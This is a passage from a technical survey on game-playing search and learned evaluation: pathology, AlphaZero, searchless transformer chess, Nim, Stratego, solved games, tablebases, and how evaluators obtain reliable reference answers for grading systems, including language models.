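These experiments show that ten times more search may fail to fix a weakness in the method. They used a few positions and the plain form of UCT, so they don't rule out playing chess with this kind of tree search. AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength in chess with a Monte Carlo tree search that relied on a neural network instead of random games.

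### When deeper search gives worse moves

In some games, searching deeper makes a program's choices worse, an effect that researchers call game-tree pathology. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that it occurs in an infinite family of artificial games. In the simplest of them, every position has two moves, and a player who can win always has exactly one winning move. Nau tested five imperfect evaluation functions on this game. With each of them, the accuracy of minimax fell towards 50%, the same as choosing at random, as the search went deeper without reaching the end of the game. A search that reached the end would be exact. Accuracy fell because a deeper search is more likely to give both moves the same score, which leaves the program to choose at random.

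Zuckerman and colleagues use arithmetic to show how looking ahead can add errors. Suppose an evaluation function mistakes a won position for a lost one, or the reverse, 10% of the time, and its errors are independent. A player has two moves. If both win, searching one ply ahead misjudges the position only when the function gets both wrong, which happens 1% of the time. If only one wins, the search is wrong when the function misses the win and recognises the loss, which happens 9% of the time. If both lose, a single mistake makes the position look won, so the error rate rises to 19%. The player in that position has lost anyway, but the error may lead the opponent, choosing a move one ply earlier, to avoid a winning move.

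Zuckerman and colleagues conclude that any game that either player could win must contain some positions like this. The damage is usually small in real games, and Nau saw no sign of pathology in chess or checkers. One reason is that his proof assumed that errors were unrelated, whereas neighbouring positions in a real game tend to resemble each other. A player who is a queen ahead is probably still a queen ahead two plies later.

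Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found that pathology, where deeper search leads to worse decisions, is most likely when there are many legal moves, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation function gives only a few distinct scores. In chess endgames, between 5.5% and 9.2% of positions were pathological, although deeper search helped overall. A version of the African game Kalah with enough moves per turn was pathological throughout.

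Nguyen and Ramanujan found the same effect in Monte Carlo tree search, using artificial games in which they could set how often a move other than the best one turns a win into a loss. When every such move lost, UCT chose worse moves after a long search than after a short one, whatever the other settings. When half of the other moves were safe, the effect almost vanished. They also sampled chess positions and found that in 40–50% of them, more than nine in ten of the other moves changed the result. This makes the effect conceivable in chess, but they demonstrated it only in their artificial games, where, unlike in chess, the proportion of such moves stays the same throughout.

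### Arimaa, a game designed to defeat search

After Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, the computer engineer Omar Syed designed Arimaa, a game that people could play with a chess set but that computers would find hard. Syed and Syed (2003) presented it as resistant to brute-force search. Each turn, a player takes up to four steps with one or more pieces, and stronger pieces can push, pull or freeze weaker ones. A player wins by getting a rabbit, the weakest piece, to the far side of the board. There are about 17,000 legal moves per turn, nearly 70 times as many as in Go. Without pruning, a billion evaluations would cover only about two turns.

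Syed (2015) recalls offering $10,000 for a program that could beat the top human Arimaa player before 2020. ICGA's *Arimaa Computer Championship Challenge 2004* reports that he won all eight games against the program Bomb in the first challenge match in 2004. Human players won convincingly every year until 2015, when Wu's program SHARP beat three strong players by a total of 7–2. Wu admits that some luck was probably necessary.

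SHARP used alpha-beta search, as Deep Blue had, with a handwritten evaluation function. Earlier attempts to apply Monte Carlo tree search to Arimaa had not worked well. Wu's main advance was in move ordering. He fitted a statistical model to thousands of expert games to predict which move an expert would choose. On about 21,000 new positions, the expert's actual move was in the top 1% of the model's list 81% of the time, and in the top 20% more than 99% of the time. SHARP could therefore search lower-ranked moves less deeply with little risk.

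The model took about a tenth of a second to rank the moves in one position, which was too slow for the millions of positions inside the tree, so Wu used it only for the current position on the board. For the rest, he wrote rules that directly generated about 3% of the legal moves, mainly those that made or defended against a threat. These rules raised SHARP's strength by 80 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning odds of about three to one. A better rule for judging piece placement added nearly as much, so the victory didn't come from search alone.

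Arimaa shows that a large branching factor is a poor guide to how hard a game is for a computer. The number of moves worth searching and the compute a program needs to find them matter more. The chess method, with better move ordering, beat strong Arimaa players in 2015, before any program had beaten a top professional at Go, which has far fewer moves per turn. The figure of 17,000 also depends on what counts as a move. For years, SHARP's search treated each step as a ply, which gave about 30 choices at a time without changing the game.

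A large number of possible moves makes a game harder for people too, so an evaluator can't assume that a high branching factor favours people over computers. Wu thought Arimaa favoured people because the board changes slowly relative to the number of possible moves, which lets them plan ahead. Arimaa also has few easy captures, so a program needs good long-term judgement.

### Fixing and reporting the search budget

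The strength of a program that searches depends on how much it searches, so a score means little without the search budget. On the Arimaa website, SHARP's ratings in 2011, 2012 and 2014 were between 114 and 159 points lower at two minutes per move than at 15 seconds, probably because its human opponents also had more time and gained more from it.

Evaluators can limit a search by time or by number of positions. Results under a time limit depend on the hardware. A position limit ignores how long each position takes to judge, and Campbell and colleagues point out that an improved evaluation function can weaken an ordinary chess program by slowing it down. Evaluators can avoid these problems by reporting both the time and the number of positions, along with the hardware. Ramanujan and colleagues counted positions when they compared UCT with minimax, which let them show that UCT missed traps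 even with ten times as many positions.

Language models also have a budget, which is the text they generate while working out a move. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran the models on Game Arena with each provider's default limits and reported the amount of text and the cost per turn. Their ranking therefore compares the models at their default limits, and different limits might change the order.

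Systems also differ in how much they gain from extra thinking time. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor, gained more from it than conventional engines did, so one system can be weaker than another on a small budget and stronger on a large one. They also report that a language model's accuracy often rises by a roughly equal amount each time its computation is multiplied by the same factor. It therefore makes sense to increase test budgets by a constant factor, for example to 1, 10 and 100 times the smallest.

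Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting results against the search budget before relying on a search method. Their own tests ran from 10 to 100,000 rounds of search. A falling curve would indicate pathology, meaning that more search leads to worse play. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score there is only a lower bound on how well the system can play.

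## How learned evaluation functions work and where they fail

Handwritten evaluation functions worked badly in Go, and each new game needed its own experts. A program can learn the function instead if each training position has a target value. That target can come from the final result of a game that passed through the position, or from a search that starts there.

### Learning from game results

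In backgammon, the dice can fall in 21 different ways and each roll allows about 20 plays, so a program can't look far ahead. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described a program that relied on a learned evaluation instead. Its neural network estimated each side's chance of winning, and it learned by playing against itself. After each move, it compared its estimate for the new position with its estimate for the one before. If the estimate rose from 60% to 70%, the earlier figure was probably too low, so the program adjusted the network to raise it. At the end of the game it used the actual result instead of an estimate. The change to the network's weights w after move t is

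Δw = α (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k),

where Y(t) is the estimate at move t, α sets the size of the adjustment, and ∇Y(k) is the direction in which changing the weights raises the estimate for position k fastest. The sum runs over all positions so far, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much the earlier ones change.

After 1.5 million games against itself, TD-Gammon lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point over 40 games. Tesauro thought the dice helped the program learn by pushing it into a wide variety of positions and by making the true winning chances change gradually from one position to the next, which is easier for a network to learn.

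AlphaGo is the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Its developers first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human expert's next move, then improved it by self-play. They also trained a value network to predict the winner. When they trained the value network on every position from complete games, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by one stone but share the same winner. They solved this by generating 30 million self-play games and taking one position from each.

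### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaZero does without the human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and a network with random weights. For any position, the network produces a policy p, which assigns a probability to each move, and a value v, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 to +1. Training repeats a cycle:

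1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move, it runs a tree search of 800 simulations guided by the network.
2. It picks a move at random, in proportion to how often the search visited each one. The visit shares, π, become the training target for the policy.
3. When the game ends, the result z (+1, 0 or −1) becomes the target for the value of every position in it.
4. The program adjusts the network to reduce its error on both targets, and uses the new network in the next games.

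The quantity it reduces, known as the loss, is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network predicts 0.2 and the player wins, the penalty is 0.8² = 0.64. The second term is smallest when the policy matches the search. If the search gave two moves 75% and 25% of its visits and the policy gave each 50%, the term is 0.69, compared with 0.56 for a perfect match. The third term discourages large weights.

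The policy improves because the search plays better than the network alone. Each round trains the network to choose, without searching, the moves that the previous version found only by searching. The better network then makes the next search stronger.

Inside the tree, AlphaZero chooses the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + C × p(a) × √n / (1 + n(a)),

where Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, n(a) is the number of visits to the move, n is the total for all moves, and C is a constant. Unlike UCT, the formula multiplies the exploration bonus by the policy. With C = 1 and 100 visits so far, an untried move that the policy rates at 20% gets a bonus of 2, while one rated at 1% gets 0.1. UCT tries every legal move at least once, but AlphaZero can ignore most of them. The drawback is that it may take a long time to notice a winning move that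 the policy rates near zero.

The bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, so a long search depends mainly on the value estimates. Neumann and Gros (2024) explain in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that replacing the value output with random numbers would make the program play almost at random, whereas giving every move the same policy score would only somewhat weaken it.

The chess version played 44 million training games in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate them. It overtook the engine Stockfish after four hours. Silver and colleagues used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, apart from scaling the random noise that encourages exploration.

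### Judging fewer positions better

In a 100-game chess match in 2017, AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 28 games and drew the other 72, although it examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. Stockfish was not playing under its best conditions, because the match fixed the time at one minute per move and gave it only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, reported a fairer match, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. Chess.com's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that AlphaZero stayed well ahead even with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and fell behind only when it had a thirtieth.

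These speeds show that better judgement of each position can make up for examining about a thousand times fewer positions. They do not compare the amount of computation, because each of AlphaZero's evaluations runs a deep network, and AlphaZero ran on four specialised chips while Stockfish ran on 44 ordinary processor cores.

How AlphaZero combines evaluations probably matters too. A network makes occasional large errors, and minimax passes the largest ones up to the root of the tree. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging many evaluations, as Monte Carlo tree search does, lets the errors cancel. The same averaging made UCT miss forced wins in the search-trap experiments. It works better in AlphaZero because the policy steers the search towards strong replies.

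Chess engines have since adopted neural networks without giving up much speed. In August 2020, the Stockfish project added a small network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network learned from the engine's own evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth, so a quick calculation imitates the result of a slower search. Its inputs record which pieces stand on which squares. An ordinary move changes only a few of them, so the program can update the large first layer from the previous position instead of recalculating it, and the later layers are small.

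According to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, the network halved Stockfish's speed from about 100 million positions per second to 50 million, while Leela Chess Zero, the open version of AlphaZero, reached about 40,000. The network justified the lost speed, and Stockfish 16.1 dropped the handwritten evaluation altogether. Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second on the most powerful hardware, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18.

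The two designs are still close in strength. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. But *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network design added more than 100 points to Leela's rating, and that Leela then beat Stockfish in the final of a 32-engine knockout and won two other large tournaments.

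### Chess with no search at all

If a network can learn to predict the results of a search, it might not need to search at all. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million human chess games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chance after each move. To play, the program scores every legal move once and picks the one with the highest score.

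The chess model from Ruoss and colleagues reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. They also ran a tournament between programs and tested each one on 10,000 puzzles.

| Program | Search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | none | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | one move ahead | 1992 | 82.0% |
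| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | one move ahead | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The transformer nearly matched AlphaZero with search on the puzzles, but in games it was 171 Elo points weaker than AlphaZero and about 400 points weaker than the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data. Memorisation can't explain its puzzle score, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

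The network's rating of 2895 came from games against people. Against other programs on Lichess, it was rated 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that a program would play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had help during play. Because it couldn't see earlier positions, the researchers added a check for draws by repetition. In completely winning positions, it sometimes failed to make progress because a mate in three and a mate in five both counted as a 100% chance of winning. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the researchers had Stockfish confirm this and choose among them.

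Later networks are stronger and need less computation. Monroe and colleagues trained a 191-million-parameter network on games that Leela had played against itself with search. Choosing moves from its policy alone, the network was rated 2374 on a scale that fixes Ruoss and colleagues' network at 2299, and it used about one fifty-sixth as much computation per move as theirs. Looking one move ahead with its value output raised its rating to 2466, about the same as AlphaZero's with 400 simulations, although the two ratings come from different tournaments.

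Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, pointed out that a network trained to imitate a search isn't necessarily the best player without one. They trained the Leela network further on games it played against itself with no search. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9% of their puzzles, up from 93.9%, and 81% of mates in four, up from 77%, while its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. Another copy, trained only on puzzles, improved most at tactics but lost about 260 Elo points.

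That result is a reason for caution about using puzzles to measure playing strength. So is the tournament table, in which Leela's policy and Ruoss and colleagues' transformer have almost the same rating but differ by nearly seven points in puzzle accuracy. A position presented as a puzzle is known to contain something to find, but most positions in a game contain no winning tactic.

### How training and playing compute trade off

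How much computation a learned evaluation needs depends on the game. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied this using Hex, whose board size can change without changing the rules. He trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. He played every snapshot against the others and used MoHex, a program that plays perfectly up to 9×9, as the zero point of the rating scale.

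Once a network had begun to improve, multiplying its training compute by ten added about 500 Elo points on every board size. Doubling the compute therefore adds about 150 points, enough to win roughly two games in three against a network trained with half as much. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven and the compute needed to start beating random play by four. Jones could predict results on the larger boards from the smaller ones, and his predictions improved as he included more board sizes.

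The sevenfold increase in training is small compared with the growth in positions. Going from 8×8 to 9×9 adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty or hold either colour, so the number of arrangements grows about a hundred million times. The networks evidently learned patterns that apply to many positions. Even so, if training kept growing sevenfold with each step in board size, perfect play on a 13×13 board would take about 2,400 times as much training as on 9×9.

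Jones also varied the size of the search during play, from 1 to 512 positions. Ten times more training let a network reach the same rating with about one fifteenth of the search compute. For two networks of the same size, that should mean searching about 10 positions instead of 150. A rating at one search setting therefore can't show whether the strength comes from training or from search. Jones cautioned that the neat pattern might be specific to Hex.

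Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero networks on Connect Four, Pentago, oware and checkers and counted how often each position appeared. The counts roughly followed Zipf's law, in which the hundredth most common item is about a hundredth as common as the first. Games played at random also follow it, because every game starts from the same position and then branches out.

In Connect Four, where a solver can give the exact value of any position, the networks were most accurate on the most common positions. These are mostly openings, which take a conventional search the longest to solve. The networks' accuracy therefore depended more on how often a position came up than on how hard it was to solve. This means an average score can be high even when the networks are weak on rare positions, which is where attacks on superhuman Go programs succeed.

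In oware and checkers, players capture pieces until few remain, so many games end in the same handful of positions, and those positions are among the most common in training. Beyond a certain size, larger networks for these two games played worse. In oware, the larger networks evaluated late positions more accurately and openings less accurately. The largest one learned the openings early in training and then partly forgot them. The late-game gain is worth less than the opening loss, because search can easily handle an almost empty board. Neumann and Gros suspect that the forgetting causes the decline in strength, but removing the late positions from training did not fix the decline, so the cause is uncertain.

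### Nim, a simple game that self-play learns badly

In Nim, players take turns removing one or more objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Perfect play depends on how many ones are in each column when the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win by making every count even on each turn.

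Nim heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110 in binary. Each column has two ones, an even number, so the player to move loses. Adding one object to the last heap makes it 111. The last column then has three ones, and the player to move wins by taking the extra object away.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) built an AlphaZero-style program for Nim. It learned to play well with five heaps, improved much more slowly with six, and made hardly any progress with seven. Their seven-heap game has only 49 objects and is tiny compared with chess.

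The difficulty is parity, which means whether a count is odd or even. For example, a string of ten random binary digits may contain an odd or even number of ones. Someone who sees nine or fewer of the digits still has exactly a 50% chance of guessing which, because the remaining digits are equally likely to make the count odd or even.

Neural networks learn by small adjustments, each of which has to reduce the error a little. In chess, a network can first learn that an extra queen is good, then refine its estimate using king safety and pawn placement. Each step improves the estimate, and an estimate based on only part of the board is still useful. With parity (whether the relevant binary digits contain an odd or even number of 1s), the error barely falls until the network combines all of those digits correctly, so the adjustments have no clear direction. More examples alone don't solve this.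 When the examples contain no errors, ordinary algebra can work out which digits matter from little more than one example per digit, but the usual training methods don't do that algebra.

Self-play makes learning harder because its examples contain errors. Early on, both sides play badly, so the winner of a game is weak evidence of who would have won from its opening position with perfect play. Search can correct these errors near the end of the game, when it can reach the final position. With more heaps, it can't look far enough ahead to supply correct values for earlier positions.

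The failure is specific to this combination of network, training targets and search. Riis later proved that even limited networks can in principle play Nim perfectly if they also see recent moves, because they can then track what each move changed instead of computing the parity from scratch. The proof doesn't establish that self-play would find suitable weights. A person or language model that has read the winning rule can play well without this training, so Nim is more a test of how a system learns than of what it can represent.

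### Stratego and hidden information

Stratego has a game tree of about 10^535 lines of play, far more than chess or Go. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of about 1.4 × 10^33 possible ways, and a piece's rank becomes known only when it fights. In two-player Texas hold'em, by contrast, an opponent can hold only 1,225 pairs of cards at the start.

Hidden information makes search difficult because a position no longer has a value of its own. In rock-paper-scissors, all three choices have an expected score of zero against an opponent who plays at random, so comparing moves by value doesn't rule out always playing rock, even though only random play is safe. Whether a move is good depends on how often the player would make it, including in situations that the opponent can't rule out. In Stratego, a bluff with a weak piece works only if the player sometimes attacks the same way with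 a strong one.

In a game with hidden information, a search has to consider the hidden arrangements that are consistent with what each player has seen, and each player's whole strategy across them. Poker programs can go through every possible hand, but Stratego has too many possible arrangements to list.

DeepMind's DeepNash, published in 2022, avoided the problem by not searching. It learned entirely from self-play, with a training method designed to approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. On the Gravon website it won 84% of 50 ranked games against experienced human players, which placed it among the top three players in the site's history, though it still wasn't clearly better than the best human players.

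In 2025, Sokota and colleagues presented Ataraxos, which combines self-play with a search designed for hidden information. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, one of the most successful Stratego players ever, winning 15, drawing four and losing one. Training cost a few thousand dollars. The result suggests that DeepNash would have benefited from search, but Ataraxos was also trained differently, so the match doesn't show how much of the improvement came from search.

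### Which tasks favour learning and which favour search

Nim has far fewer positions than Stratego but is harder for self-play. Learned evaluation functions work well when similar positions usually have similar values, because an error in one estimate is then small and what the network learns about one position carries over to others. They also need recurring patterns. A 9×9 Hex board has a hundred million times more positions than an 8×8 one, but the networks in Jones's experiments could handle the increase because groups of stones behave much the same on both.

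Self-play training also depends on fast simulation. AlphaZero needed 44 million games of chess, which a computer can play in hours because applying the rules takes very little computation. The same method would be impractical for a task in which each attempt takes minutes, even if its rules were just as exact.

Search has the advantage over a learned evaluation when a single detail decides the result. One defence is enough to refute an apparent forced mate, and a network that judges positions by their resemblance to those it has seen may miss it. The Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues started from failed on 23% of mates in four, which a search can settle by checking a limited number of lines.

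Even a very large search can fail in positions that require long-term judgement. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, in a lost position, built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated its own position as easily winning, and its evaluation stayed that way for over 100 moves. The game was a draw. The individual lines Stockfish examined were sound, but none was long enough to show that it could never break through.

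Before choosing which systems to test on a task, an evaluator can check how often small changes to a position change the correct result. They can do this on versions of the task small enough to solve exactly, changing one element of a position at a time. In Nim with several heaps, almost any change to a losing position reverses the result. If a task behaves like that, a learned system's poor score may reflect the task's structure more than its size, and the evaluator should include a search-based program for comparison.

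## Where the reference answers come from

An evaluator has to know the correct result of a position to grade a single move, or to check how often a small change to the position reverses that result. A proof is the most certain source. An exhaustive table, which stores the computed result of every position of some kind, is almost as certain, because its answers are exact unless the software or hardware made an error. A strong engine can judge any position, but it may be wrong. The final result of a game is the weakest evidence about a single move, because a player can blunder and still win if the opponent doesn't notice. Results over many games do support a rating of the player, however.

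### Three degrees of solving a game

Researchers still use the definitions of a solved game in Allis's thesis. A game is ultra-weakly solved when the result of perfect play from the starting position has been proved, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. Nash's proof that the first player wins at Hex is an example. A game is weakly solved when there is also a known strategy that guarantees this result from the start, for either player. A strongly solved game has such a strategy for every legal position.

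The strategy has to run on reasonable resources, which Allis took to mean several minutes per move on a modern computer. Without that condition, chess would count as solved, because alpha-beta search through the whole tree would play it perfectly given enough time.

Grading every move in a game between two imperfect players takes a strong solution, which gives the best move in every position. A weak solution isn't enough, because a tic-tac-toe program that has one never loses but may fail to win after its opponent blunders. The researchers who solved awari computed the best move for every position. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) note in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* that the same researchers then used these answers to grade two of the strongest awari programs of the time.

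### Connect Four, checkers and Othello

Allis solved Connect Four in 1988 as research for a master's thesis. The first player can force a win.

Checkers, which has about 5 × 10^20 positions, took far longer. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch et al., 2007) proved that perfect play leads to a draw. The work began in 1989, stopped for several years because the problem was too hard for the computers of the 1990s, and used more than 200 processors at its peak. One program computed the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, while others searched forward from the start of the game until they reached those positions. Captures are compulsory, so pieces disappear quickly and the search could get down to ten pieces. It covered roughly 10^14 positions and had to settle only 19 of the 300 or so three-move openings, because the others were duplicates or couldn't affect the result.

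In Othello the board fills up instead of emptying, so there is no small set of late positions to store. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) used Edax, a strong Othello engine, to estimate the results of nearly three million positions with 50 empty squares. Takizawa then picked 2,587 that would together prove a draw if the estimates were right. Confirming those estimates meant solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and Edax searched 1.5 × 10^18 positions in all. At the speed Takizawa gives for Edax, this would take one 3 GHz processor core about 1,300 years.

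Both solutions are weak. The Othello program never loses from the starting position, but Takizawa doesn't guarantee that it will take advantage of an opponent's blunder. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the ten games in which language models now compete on Game Arena, of which only checkers and Connect Four have complete solutions.

Much of the computation in Takizawa's work went into positions that the engine Edax had already judged clearly won or lost, and some took a very long time to solve. Takizawa suspects that Edax's evaluation function makes large, systematic errors in positions that seldom arise in real games. An evaluator who generates unusual positions to avoid contamination may therefore be using an engine where it is least reliable.

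How far to trust a proof depends partly on who can check it. Storing the whole checkers proof would have taken tens of terabytes, so Schaeffer and colleagues kept only the top ten million positions and recomputed the rest on request. They checked their results for consistency and argued that a stray error would almost certainly not change the final result. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) shows that a version of chess on a 5×5 board is a draw, and a person can check its entire proof.

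### How a program builds an endgame tablebase

A table of results can be built backwards from the end of a game, using the results already found to work out each new one. In the stone game, for example, players take turns removing one or two stones, and a player who can't move loses. With no stones left, the player to move has lost. With one or two, that player wins by taking them all. With three, either move leaves the opponent a winning pile, so the player to move loses.

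A chess program does the same with every arrangement of a given set of pieces:

1. It marks each checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, and records the remaining positions as draws.

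A capture leads to a table with fewer pieces and a promotion to one with fewer pawns, so the program has to build those tables first. Lichess' *Op1*, a post about the chess website's new tables, gives the example of a rook and three pawns against a rook and pawn, which requires tables for 175 eight-piece endings that promotions could produce. Considering only promotions to a queen would reduce the number to eight but make some answers wrong.

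Complete tables now cover every chess ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings, and are free to use. There are about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10^16 with eight. Early in 2026 Lichess added eight-piece tables for positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. These tables take up 63 tebibytes and cover only 1.3% of eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. The programmer behind the most widely used tables, who posts as syzygy, estimated in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* that a full eight-piece set would take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes, and doubted that anyone would finish it soon.

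The evaluator also has to match the table to the rules of the test. In chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. The Syzygy tables for up to seven pieces account for this rule, but the new eight-piece tables record the number of moves to the next capture, promotion or mate, so a position they list as a win may be a draw in a real game.

### Grading Leela against perfect play

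Tablebases make it possible to measure how far a strong program is from perfect play. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela Chess Zero on nine types of ending with three or four pieces in *On the Road to Perfection?*. They used every legal position in which the choice of move could change the result, about 20.7 million, counting mirror images as one position. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

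They compared a strong network with an early version trained for only 60 rounds. Each network chose moves from its policy alone, then with a tree search of 400 simulations.

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 2,062,448 (10%) | 171,949 (0.8%) |
| Strong version | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

Search cut the strong network's mistakes by a factor of 67, to about one in 29,000 positions, and it made none in positions with three pieces. Mistakes were more common in some kinds of position, though. When a queen faces a rook, only 3.4% of positions are draws, and the strong network without search lost 2% of those but made mistakes in only 0.15% of the won positions. Searching 1,600 positions instead of 400 reduced the error rate on these draws from 0.03% to 0.001%.

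Extra search didn't always help immediately. In one position the policy preferred the winning pawn move, but the search chose a king move that only drew, because the network's value estimate for it was too high. The search settled on the winning move only after about 2,700 simulations. In another position the policy was also wrong, and the search was wrong until about 12,000 simulations.

These endings are the easiest in chess. Sadmine and colleagues tested a later version of Leela on a sample of five-piece endings. Without search, its network gave up 3.4% of the wins with a bishop and knight against a pawn. The scoring is also lenient, because a program that held a won position forever without making progress would get a perfect score.

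### Using an engine as the judge

Most chess positions have too many pieces for any table to cover, so evaluators use an engine. Engines score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A move's centipawn loss is the difference between the engine's score after its preferred move and its score after the move played.

The same loss can matter a great deal or not at all. Lichess gives the example of losing 300 centipawns, which is a major blunder in an equal position and almost irrelevant in a game that is already won. Lichess therefore converts the score c into a winning chance. The formula, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, simplifies to

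Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 c)).

Dropping from 0 to −300 lowers the winning chance from 50% to 25%, while dropping from +1,000 to +700 lowers it only from 97.5% to 93%. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark for language models, labels a move an inaccuracy if it lowers the winning chance by 10 percentage points, a mistake at 20 and a blunder at 30. By those cutoffs, the loss that Lichess calls a major blunder is a mistake, so a count of blunders is hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports the cutoffs.

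The conversion also depends on who is playing. According to the same thread, an advantage of 100 centipawns in Stockfish's documentation means a 50% chance of winning and almost no chance of losing, or about 75% of the points on average. Lichess's formula gives 59%. *Game Intelligence* (2023) points out that engine evaluations assume the engine plays both sides, and a weaker player may be unable to use the same advantage.

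The score can change with the depth of the search, too. *LLM CHESS* runs Stockfish to a depth of 20 plies, and a deeper search might choose a different move. Even a very long search can be wrong. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a position in which Black can force checkmate. After examining 60 million positions, Leela gave Black less than a 6% chance of winning with any move, because it had spent over 90% of its search on the wrong move. If Leela's search had supplied the reference answer, a player who found the mate would have lost marks.

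Engines also penalise moves that are just as good in practice. Suppose two moves both win by force, and the engine scores one at +900 and the other at +500. A tablebase would count both as correct, but choosing the second loses 400 centipawns. Even after conversion to win probability, it loses 10 percentage points and counts as an inaccuracy. Yet the second move may be the better choice for a player who finds that win easier. Engines can also penalise real mistakes too little. Among moves that tablebases prove to be mistakes, Sadmine and colleagues found that the standard deviation of centipawn loss was more than four times its average.

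*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), which tests the chess commentary of language models, leaves out moves near the boundary between good and bad, where human annotators often disagree with the engine for sound practical reasons. Evaluators can also use tablebases wherever they apply, and elsewhere drop any position in which a much longer search or a second engine changes the verdict. This removes some of the hardest positions, which is a drawback if the test is meant for very strong systems.

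### Answers that are easy to check

Some tasks are hard to do but easy to check, so the evaluator doesn't need an answer key. For example, a program can confirm almost instantly that a finished Sudoku grid keeps the original clues and follows the rules. Checking the rules is also safer than comparing the grid with a stored answer, because a badly made puzzle can have more than one solution.

In a constraint problem, such as a Sudoku or a timetable without clashes, the solver has to assign values without breaking any of a list of rules. A proposed solution is easy to check, but a claim that no solution exists may not be. For example, the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour, and a computer can check such a colouring in a moment. This is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825, and the proof that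 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced in 2016 took up about 200 terabytes. An evaluator who includes puzzles without solutions should therefore ask for a proof that a program can check, since a system could otherwise score points by guessing "impossible".

Formal proof is the extreme case, because a prover can have infinitely many moves at a single step. Suppose the goal in Lean is to prove that some whole number squared equals 1,369. The prover can propose any whole number, so no program could list and grade every move. But if the prover proposes 37, Lean only has to check that 37 × 37 = 1,369. Lean's kernel checks only the finished proof, not what the prover tried along the way.

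A failed attempt shows much less, because the theorem may be too hard for the system or may not be provable at all. Lean gives only a warning when a proof uses the placeholder "sorry" to leave a gap, and it lets users add new axioms, which it accepts without proof. The evaluator's software should reject both and confirm that the system proved the original theorem, not an altered version.

### When the formal statement is wrong

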